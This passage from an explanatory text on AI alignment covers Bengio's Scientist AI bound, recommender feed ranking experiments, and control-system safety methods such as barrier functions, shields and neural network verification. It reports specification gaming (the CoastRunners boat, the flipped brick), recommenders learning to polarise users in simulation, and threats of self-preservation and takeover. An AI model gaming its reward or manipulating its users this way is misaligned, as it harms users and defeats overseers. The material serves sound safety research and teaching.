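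The predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data present most text as something a person wrote, so "the bank is sound" becomes "the author wrote that the bank is sound". The predictor then has to model why people say things, including whether they are right, instead of continuing their text as they would. Bengio and colleagues hope that this will keep it from acquiring human drives such as self-preservation.

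Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it may penalise the predictor for wrong forecasts but may never reward it for what its forecasts cause. This rules out the polling company's method of selection. Finally, a guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm too much.

Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

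P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

If all possible predictors are sorted into bands by training loss, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, counting predictors as often as they would occur before training. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

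The inequality is proved, but the design is safe only if both numbers are small, and Bengio and colleagues support that with arguments rather than measurements. They reason that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which are rare among random predictors, and that training has no direct signal favouring such errors. The argument is weakest for *C*. Training selects strongly for capability, and if the internal processes that make a predictor capable also tend to make it pursue goals, *C* could be large even though nobody rewarded those goals. The paper treats such a link as an accidental correlation that has to remain bounded.

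One of its examples also shows a limit of consequence-invariance. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. A predictor that meets the formal requirement must treat up and down as mirror images, so it cannot drive the number to +10 from both sides, but it could still drive the number to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

Bengio and colleagues write that the theorem does not cover misuse, harm from honest mistakes, interactions between several predictors, or dangers that are not evident in the data. They have not yet written the algorithm that would turn ordinary text into records of who said what. The guarantee also does not extend to agents that people build on top of the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component of a larger system with independent verification and operational controls. *Fundamental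 Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) adds that if one group can build an oracle, others presumably can too, so the safety of one system is little evidence that the others are safe.

For performative predictions, the design separates forecasting from choosing what to publish. The predictor estimates what would happen after each possible announcement, and ordinary code that people can inspect picks one. In the bank example, the predictor would find that 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be correct if published, and the code could follow a written rule to publish the one least likely to ruin the bank. Someone has to write that rule and take responsibility for it, because 0.1 and 0.9 are equally good by the Brier score.

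## What does alignment mean for a recommender system?

The recommender systems behind most social media feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, such as the chance that a user will click, like, reply or keep watching. The main alignment problem is that people often engage with things they would rather not see. Researchers have tested several other ways of ranking real feeds, which greatly change what people see and slightly change how they feel about their political opponents. These tests don't settle whose preferences should determine the ranking.

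### Predict, weight and sort

A typical feed first gathers candidate posts. A model predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each post, and the system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results and sorts the posts by the total. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, write the score of item *i* for user *u* as

score(*u*, *i*) = Σ *w*ₖ*f*ₖ(*u*, *i*),

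where *f*ₖ is usually the predicted probability of action *k* and *w*ₖ is its weight.

Suppose a model predicts whether a user will click on a post and whether the user would later call it "worth my time":

| | Click | Worth my time | Score, weights (1, 0) | Score, weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Post B | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

Post A comes first if only clicks count, and post B comes first if the second answer counts twice as much as a click. The order changes when the second answer's weight passes 0.10/0.07, or about 1.43, times the weight of a click. The four probabilities are the same in both cases and could be perfectly calibrated, so no test of accuracy can show which weights are right.

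*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of the code that X (formerly Twitter) published for its "For You" feed, describes a much larger version. The system gathers a few thousand posts, makes about sixty predictions for each and shows the viewer 35 of the posts. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post −234. The weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of what other users did, so it is wrong to conclude, as some people did, that one report cancels 468 likes. A 10% chance of a like or a 1% chance of a reply adds 0.05 to the score, and a chance of about 1 in 4,700 of a report subtracts the same amount.

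The weights are large partly because some actions are rare, but they also reflect choices about what the feed is for. X currently raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and viewer follow each other. In 2023, according to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, a reply had 54 times the weight of a like, compared with ten times now. Platforms typically choose weights through A/B tests, which show different versions of the feed to randomly chosen users. If a platform picks the version that keeps people on the site longest, it has chosen time on site as its target, with the usual risks of optimizing for a proxy.

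Human feedback on single items is useful for recommenders, though not for risk scorers, because a user can say whether a post was worth reading but a patient cannot say whether 0.31 was the right risk score. However, the user still cannot judge whether 0.34 was the right score for the post, and never sees most of the posts ranked below it. Nobody can tell from one ranking how thousands of rankings will affect a person's mood or opinions over a year.

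### What people click on and what they say they want

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preferences. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on Twitter in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 users. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

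The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
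| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Users therefore liked the engagement feed slightly better overall but liked its political tweets less. Yet Twitter's tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed. The comparison feed contained only accounts that users had chosen to follow, so those choices alone cannot explain the extra anger. But the algorithm may have influenced whom they followed, in which case the study understates the algorithm's total effect.

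Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. For each user, they took the roughly twenty tweets from both feeds and kept the ten that the user most wanted to see. These were less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But almost all the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. The selection mostly removed attacks on the user's own group, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without making the feed more one-sided. The small pool makes the simulation a weak guide to a real platform, which could search millions of posts for civil ones from the other side.

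People can also say they want what they think they ought to want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce this bias by having 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 choose news for an imaginary person. The participants had said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. They built feeds that were higher in quality than one designed for engagement, and found them more satisfying. The study cannot show how common the gap between stated preferences and behavior is, because the researchers excluded people who did not have one.

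### Experiments that reordered real feeds

Outside researchers can now rerank a feed without the platform's cooperation, using a browser extension that reorders posts before the user sees them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X for 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer before the 2024 presidential election, and described the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the final version in 2025.

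A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four counted as polarising, and these made up 10.6% of the average feed. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved polarising posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer polarising posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79).

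In surveys inside the feed, participants also reported about five points less anger on a 100-point scale when they saw fewer polarising posts, and about five points more when they saw extra ones. These changes in emotion did not appear in the survey after the experiment. The researchers found no significant change in time on X, likes or reposts. The confidence intervals for warmth nearly reach zero, and a week is a short trial.

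*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month experiment that randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five rankers, which worked on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. One main outcome was affective polarisation, measured by combining how people felt about the two parties with how comfortable they would be having friends from the other party.

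| Ranker | Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raises posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowers insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant |
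| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 credible news sources | −0.044 |

All five estimates were in the direction of less polarisation, and the combined estimate was a fall of 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05). The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, but time on X rose by 0.32. A platform could therefore adopt some of these changes without losing much engagement, and X might gain some.

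The evidence is still thin. The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three, one of which was that users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Survey responses fell from 16,823 at sign-up to 3,739 at the end, though people were no more likely to drop out of one group than another. The team's blog post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the surveys inside the feed showed no effects, whereas such surveys had shown the largest effects in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment.

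However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones. An experiment with a browser extension also cannot measure whether politicians and journalists would write differently if a whole platform changed its ranking.

### Asking users what they want

One way to use stated preferences is to survey some users about some posts, train a model to predict how other users would answer, and add the prediction to the score with its own weight. "Worth my time" in the example above is one such term. Each survey answer is a label, as a death is for a survival model, so developers can check calibration as usual.

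The main obstacle is that nobody will rate every post they see. Those who respond may also differ from those who don't. Kim and colleagues add that ratings of a few posts do not generalise well to a person's wider values. The results may also depend on the kind of group involved. Milli and colleagues contrast their finding with earlier work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, where ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group instead of increasing it.

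With CTRL-Rec, users can instead write what they want, such as "movies with a green ogre" or a lasting request never to see war films. The system adds a term to the usual score:

score(*u*, *i*) + *w* × *v*(*u*, *i*, *r*),

where *r* is the request and *v* is how well the item satisfies it. A language model could estimate *v* directly, but it would have to consider every item again for each request. Carroll and colleagues had a language model make 220,000 such judgements in advance and trained two smaller models to imitate them. One turns the user and request into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each film. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results gives an estimate of *v*. The system can calculate the films' lists beforehand, so a new request needs only one new list and can affect which films the system considers at all, not just their final order.

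In a trial, 19 users of the film site Letterboxd spent eight minutes with CTRL-Rec plus the usual filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the filters alone. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 5.4 with CTRL-Rec and 4.4 without it, and their satisfaction at 5.7 with it and 4.9 without. They marked 16% of the recommended films as interesting with CTRL-Rec and 14% without it, a difference that was not significant. These results are promising for films, but the trial was very small and its participants were mostly film enthusiasts. People choosing a film may also know better what they want than people who open a social media feed out of habit.

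### Ranking by chosen values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ranks posts by the values they express. It uses 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. As before, the system multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results and sorts the posts by their totals.

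Suppose a user sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.25 and power to −1. A post about a colleague's award that scores 2 for caring and 4 for achievement gets a total of 3. A post that scores 4 for caring but 3 for power gets a total of 1 and ranks lower.

To test whether the method's effect was noticeable, the researchers showed people two versions of their own X feed, one ranked by engagement and one by value, and asked which was which. In the first experiment, the feed used one value they cared about, and 141 people picked correctly 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves. They were right 72.6% of the time if they had changed one weight and 61.5% if they had changed more. The value ranking had almost no relation to the engagement ranking, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values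 in the engagement feeds.

People can recognise a feed without benefiting from it, and these experiments did not measure what happened to people who used one for weeks. The scores are also open to dispute. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 people rated the values in 5,211 posts and often disagreed. For example, they all saw concern for others in a post saying that not every disability is visible, but not all of them saw humility. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that their language model was closer to the average rating than a typical person was. But a user who sets "humility" to 1 presumably means humility as that user understands it. Epstein and colleagues found that an ordinary language model agreed with individuals less than they agreed with each other. After they adjusted a model to each person using a few of that person's ratings, its predictions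 matched the person better than other people's ratings did.

### Approval across opposed groups

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on both sides of a divide approve of. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one post, and 50% of each approve of another. If the groups are the same size, both posts have 50% approval overall. A ranker that multiplies the two groups' approval rates gives the first post a score of 0.09 and the second 0.25, so it ranks the second post higher.

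X uses a related method in Community Notes, which lets users add corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Wojcik and colleagues described it in *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the feature's original title. The model predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n* as

μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here μ is the overall average, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale that the model learns from the ratings. The last term accounts for approval that comes from sharing a viewpoint, so *i*ₙ measures approval across viewpoints. A note needs a high *i*ₙ to appear publicly. If 90 raters on one side call a note helpful and ten on the other side do not, its raw approval is 90%, but the model attributes most of this to viewpoint. A note that 80% of each side find helpful would have a higher *i*ₙ.

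The Diverse Approval ranker in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge used a language model, rather than such ratings, to predict whether average Democrats and average Republicans would both find a post valuable, interesting and engaging. It did not significantly reduce polarisation, and it was the only one of the five rankers that appeared to reduce time on X. This result is disappointing for predicted approval on political posts, though the estimate for one ranker is imprecise and real approval might have worked better.

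Approval from both sides can also be the wrong standard. A post that exposes wrongdoing by one party may be true and important but unpopular with that party's supporters, and a false story can appeal to everyone. Bridging requires someone to decide which division matters. A ranker that balances Democrats against Republicans may ignore a minority that both parties dislike.

### When the feed changes its users

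The methods so far have treated a person's preferences as fixed, but a system that maximises engagement over months could gain by changing them. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of the posts in a mixed feed and only 20% of strongly partisan posts, but after seeing 100 partisan posts develops a taste for them and clicks on 40%. Over 1,000 posts, the mixed feed gets 300 clicks. The partisan feed gets 380, with 20 from the first 100 posts and 360 from the other 900. A ranker that maximises total clicks will therefore choose the partisan feed, while one that maximises only the chance of the next click will choose the mixed feed.

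Evans and Kasirzadeh called this "user tampering" in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021). They simulated a political feed run by a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns the long-term value of each choice by trial and error. The algorithm consistently learned to polarise the simulated users with its early recommendations, because their later clicks then became easier to predict. Evans and Kasirzadeh wrote the rule for how the simulated users changed, so the result shows only that the incentive exists if real users respond in the same way.

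*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proposed checking for such changes before release. A developer would train a model of how users' preferences evolve from records of their past behaviour, use it to predict how a new recommender would change those preferences, and penalise changes outside a range considered safe. That range could be based, for example, on how preferences would develop without the recommender. In simulations, recommenders trained with this penalty avoided manipulating users and still got engagement. A real platform would find it hard to estimate how preferences develop without a recommender, because it has few records of people whom no recommender has influenced.

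Evidence from people shows that feeds can have lasting effects, but not that any system has learned to select posts for those effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 4,965 American users of X spent about seven weeks in 2023 on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (p = 0.004). It also raised the share who followed at least one conservative account from 8.0% to 11.7%. Among people who had already been using the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no comparable effect.

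Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. If the researchers are right, an experiment that only switches an algorithm off can miss its influence, which may be why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effects. Another possible reason for the difference is that users had chosen their original feeds, so the two groups may have been different kinds of people. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off significantly changed affective polarisation. The researchers did not need to assume that the algorithm was designed to change opinions, since a ranker that predicts only immediate engagement can shift them as a side effect.

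### Which preferences should count?

If a feed changes what someone likes, whether it satisfies their preferences depends on whether we count the earlier or the later ones. In the example with partisan posts, the user would have objected at the start but might be content at the end. A system judged only by the later preferences could succeed by making people easier to please. But if we counted only the earlier ones, it would be a failure when someone came to enjoy jazz through their feed or was persuaded by a good argument they found there.

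Defenders of revealed preferences can argue that behaviour is honest, plentiful and specific, while few people use the controls that platforms already offer. Those who favour stated preferences reply that a click can reflect habit or momentary anger. Kim and colleagues treat stated preferences as a stand-in for what people would choose after careful thought, which may also differ from what is good for them or morally right. The Twitter data support part of each view. Users did not value the political tweets that held their attention, but following their stated preferences would have removed much of what the other side had to say.

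That last result points to a conflict that better measurement of individual preferences cannot resolve. A feed that each user likes may be bad for people who never see it, for example if it makes its users more hostile to them. Stray and colleagues therefore judge feeds partly by their effects on society, and acknowledge that designing algorithms to shift people's attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions. Add News reduced polarisation but gave people a slightly worse experience. A platform, its users and a government might disagree about whether that is a good trade, because they might weigh the two outcomes differently. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues warn that platforms or governments could use value-based ranking to impose their own values.

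Written requests partly solve this problem, because people can use them to say how they would like to change. Someone who asks CTRL-Rec for "respectful posts with a different perspective than mine" has agreed in advance to some influence on their opinions. But most people never write such requests. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was X's default.

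## What does alignment mean for a control system?

A control system is aligned if its behaviour meets a requirement that captures what people want. Almost everyone agrees that a car should not hit the one in front, whereas people disagree about what a feed is for. People can learn little about alignment from a single command, just as they can learn little from a single risk score. Braking at 2 metres per second squared (m/s²) is more than enough if the car ahead is 60 metres away but may be too weak if it is 20 metres away. But anyone with a record of the gap and speed over the next five seconds can check whether the car kept its distance, without judging any single command. For small systems, engineers can prove in advance that a requirement will hold, though only in a mathematical model of the world.

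### Turning a sentence into a number

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Maler and Nickovic introduced it in 2004, and *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains that it added continuous signals and explicit time limits to an older logic for sequences of separate steps. Take the sentence "for the next five seconds, the gap in metres must be at least 1.2 times the speed in metres per second". As a formula, it is

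G[0,5] (gap − 1.2 × speed ≥ 0),

where G means "always" and the square brackets give the time window in seconds. F means "eventually", or at least once in the window.

A trajectory also gets a robustness value, which measures by how much it meets or misses the requirement. A positive value means the trajectory meets the requirement, and a negative value means it does not. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) defines the value for "always" as the smallest margin in the window and the value for "eventually" as the largest. Two requirements joined by "and" get the lower of their values.

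Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s is 20 metres behind one travelling at a steady 10 m/s. The table shows the rear car's margin, gap − 1.2 × speed, for two constant braking rates.

| Seconds | Margin, braking at 1 m/s² | Margin, braking at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | −1.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −3.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −4.9 | 3.2 |
| 4 | −5.2 | 7.6 |
| 5 | −4.5 | 14.0 |

The lowest margins fall between the whole seconds, so the exact robustness values are −5.22 and 0.31. A computer can score thousands of simulated journeys this way and search for the worst.

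### Correcting a command before it takes effect

Scoring a journey afterwards does not prevent a crash. A control barrier function turns the requirement into a limit on each command. Let *h* be the margin, so that the car meets the requirement whenever *h* is at least zero. The controller must then obey

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where d*h*/d*t* is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a constant that engineers choose. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all.

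In the example, the margin *h* is 20 − 1.2 × 15, or 2 metres. With α at 0.5, it may fall by at most 1 metre per second. The gap is closing at 5 metres per second, and an acceleration *a* changes 1.2 × speed by 1.2*a* each second. So −5 − 1.2*a* must be at least −1, which requires *a* to be −3.33 m/s² or lower. If a learned controller proposes braking at 2 m/s², the filter raises this to 3.33 m/s². If it proposes 4 m/s², the filter leaves the command unchanged. The filter works the same way whatever is inside the learned controller.

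If the car always brakes exactly as hard as the condition demands, this happens:

| Seconds | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | *h* | Required braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 16.3 | 12.6 | 1.21 | 1.66 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 11.4 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 12.8 | 10.4 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The margin keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The filter is more restrictive than necessary here, since steady braking at 2 m/s² would also have kept the car within the rule. It overrides that command because it checks only the present moment, and the braking might not continue.

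The guarantee holds only if the car can always carry out some permitted command. On ice, where the brakes might decelerate the car at only 1.5 m/s², the margin would fall to −1.4 even with the brakes fully on. Engineers therefore have to choose an *h* that accounts for the brakes' limits, which is often the hardest part of the design.

### Shields and backup controllers

If a system has a limited number of possible situations and actions, engineers can work out in advance which actions could eventually lead to an unsafe state. A shield is a component that blocks those actions and lets the learned controller choose among the rest.

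Runtime assurance pairs a learned controller with a simple backup controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches control to the backup when needed. The monitor has to switch early enough for the backup to work. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s, and the backup brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of half a second. The car travels 7.5 metres during the delay and 18.75 metres while braking, so the backup has to take over at least 26.25 metres before the obstacle. Only the monitor and the backup need a proof, so the learned controller can be as complicated as its developers like.

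In 2018 DeepMind described a learned controller that chose new cooling settings for Google's data centres every five minutes. The software checked each setting against safety limits written by the centres' operators, and the local control system checked it again. Operators could switch back to the ordinary automatic controls at any time.

Researchers at the University of Würzburg trained a controller in simulation, and in October 2025 it turned InnoCube, a small satellite in orbit, to a chosen orientation. Engineers can write such a requirement as a target and a permitted error, and use the satellite's own measurements to check whether it was met.

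### Putting the limit into training

Constrained reinforcement learning trains the controller itself to respect a limit. It looks for behaviour that will

maximise E[Σ *r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ *c*ₜ] ≤ *d*,

where *r*ₜ is the reward at time *t*, *c*ₜ is a cost such as a second spent too close to the car in front, and *d* is the limit. A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. It raises λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Developers can then set a limit in units that people understand, instead of guessing how large a penalty should be.

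However, the limit applies only to the average. If *d* is one second per journey, a controller can meet it by never getting too close on 99 journeys and spending 100 seconds too close on the next. The controller also learns what to avoid partly by doing it, so developers usually train it in a simulator. A filter or backup is still useful after such training but will have to intervene less often.

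### Proving what a neural network will do

Verification tools try to prove that a network's output meets a requirement for every input in a stated range. Most networks in this research use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network sends *x* to one unit and −*x* to another and adds their outputs, and *x* can be anywhere between −1 and 1. Each unit outputs at most 1, so a quick calculation bounds the sum at 2, which is too loose to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. If the tool splits the range at zero, one unit outputs 0 in each half, so the sum is at most 1 and the proof succeeds.

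The best tools combine fast bounds with splitting, but each unit they split can double the number of cases. A network with 300 units could require checking up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

The standard test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. The first attempts to check a requirement took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools settled all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case. The tools proved that the requirement held in 139 cases and found an input that violated it in the other 47.

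The table shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did on some of the benchmarks.

| Network's task | Parameters | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Classifying malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 of 150 |
| Classifying images into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| Classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |
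| Classifying images (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Across the main track, the tool settled 2,575 of 2,699 cases, or 95%, but 40% of those cases came from the tiny sentence classifiers. How hard a case is depends on more than the network's size. The transformers are small but contain operations that are hard to bound, while some of the VGG-16 cases allow only one pixel to change. The tool's developers had proposed the 100-class and transformer benchmarks and removed easy cases from them, so the tool's rates on those two benchmarks understate what it can do.

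*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the competition had 3,618 cases. α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, came second. A new file format lets a requirement refer to the same network more than once. Rules that compare two outputs, such as "predicted survival must not rise with cancer stage", need this. One of the new benchmarks tests ACAS Xu networks for rules of this kind, and another concerns cruise control.

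Verification tools can be wrong. In 2025 the organisers included 50 deliberately false requirements whose counterexamples are hard to find. One tool "proved" 12 of them and another 18, probably because of bugs. Kaulen and colleagues also found inputs that broke a requirement on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. A long-term goal is for tools to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

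### From the network to the whole journey

Most of these cases concern a single use of a network, but a controller acts repeatedly, and each command affects its next input. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026), Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues present results for networks connected to equations of motion. A tool takes a range of possible starting states and calculates, step by step, a region certain to contain every state the system could reach. If that region never touches the unsafe states, the system meets the safety requirement.

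In one case, a neural network with five layers of 20 units controls the cruise control of a car following another that suddenly slows down. For five seconds, the gap must stay at least 10 metres plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. A tool called CORA proved this in about three seconds for every starting gap between 79 and 100 metres and a narrow range of speeds. Of its 23 cases, CORA proved 14, found violations in seven and left two undecided. In one of the undecided cases, a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, simulated runs looked stable, but the calculated range of possible states grew too large to be useful.

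The way developers train a controller can make it much easier to verify. Sasaki and colleagues compare two networks that steer a robot around an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the network with ordinary training and two seconds to verify the network whose training accounted for uncertainty about the robot's state.

Another case shows how much a proof depends on its model of people. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises pilots to climb or descend, and the pilot may choose among several accelerations that comply with the advice. CORA proved that if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, the aircraft will stay out of the danger zone at two of the four initial rates of descent tested. If the pilot makes the worst permitted choice, only one of the four is safe. At 22.5 feet per second, the same network is provably safe under the first assumption and provably unsafe under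 the second.

Sensors matter just as much. If a radar overestimates the gap by 3 metres, the car in the earlier example appears to have a margin of 2 metres when its true margin is −1. A proof about the measured gap is still correct even though the car is already too close. Engineers can include a range of sensor errors in the model, but this makes the controller more cautious or the proof harder.

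### Meeting the requirement and missing the point

The requirement can also be wrong. In 2016 OpenAI trained a system to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's points as the reward. The boat circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets whenever they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. In 2017 DeepMind researchers tried to train a simulated robot arm to stack a red brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. The arm turned the brick upside down instead of stacking it. AI safety researchers call this specification gaming, a failure of outer alignment.

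The car-following rule has the same weakness. The highest robustness value any journey can have is 2, because the margin is 2 at the start. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops achieves this, so a controller trained only to raise the value could learn to stop in the middle of a motorway. Suppose the engineers add that the car's speed must eventually come within 1 m/s of the other car's. The stopping car meets this too, because its speed passes through 10 m/s on the way to zero. They would have to require that, within ten seconds, the car begins a period of at least ten seconds at about the right speed:

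F[0,10] G[0,10] (|speed − 10| ≤ 1).

Engineers can find such loopholes by having a computer search for trajectories that meet every requirement, and then watching a few of them. Watching trajectories is a much better use of human judgement than rating single commands, because a person can see at once that a car has stopped on a motorway.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of engineering to AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of AI systems for safety-critical uses should provide a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that anyone can audit.

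Their case rests partly on the limits of testing. They suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but add that this could change if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars. Even the first inference is generous, because a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. The usual 95% upper bound after such a test is about three failures per million miles. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

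Under this proposal, a self-driving car would use runtime assurance on a larger scale, combining a main system with monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold and backups that offer weaker guarantees but rely on fewer assumptions.

The main objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs can guarantee only what happens in a simplified picture of the physical world, and that the models and measurements needed for the most serious threats do not exist. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave several replies:

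- A world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.
- An AI could take over only by carrying out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too.
- Every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them openly.

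The formula in the first reply also shows that the approach needs a very small ε to give a useful guarantee over long periods. The cruise controller acts ten times a second. If ε is 0.001, a five-second proof holds with probability of at least 95%, but for an hour of driving the bound is practically zero. Raising the bound to 99.9% for an hour would require an ε below about three in a hundred million. The second reply is weaker than it looks, because a system can succeed with a rough model if it corrects its plans as it goes, whereas a proof has to cover everything relevant that might happen. The third reply is sound, but it is a stronger argument for writing assumptions down than for proofs.

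People are especially hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for every behaviour in a broad set instead of predicting one. This can reduce the number of actions that count as safe. In the VerticalCAS results, allowing for every permitted choice by the pilot left only one of the four descent rates safe.

Writing specifications is a separate difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers routinely write them for controllers, but that writing one for a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice is much harder, because whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world. They also warn that a measurable proxy for harm may stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimises for it. One precaution is to use specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further.

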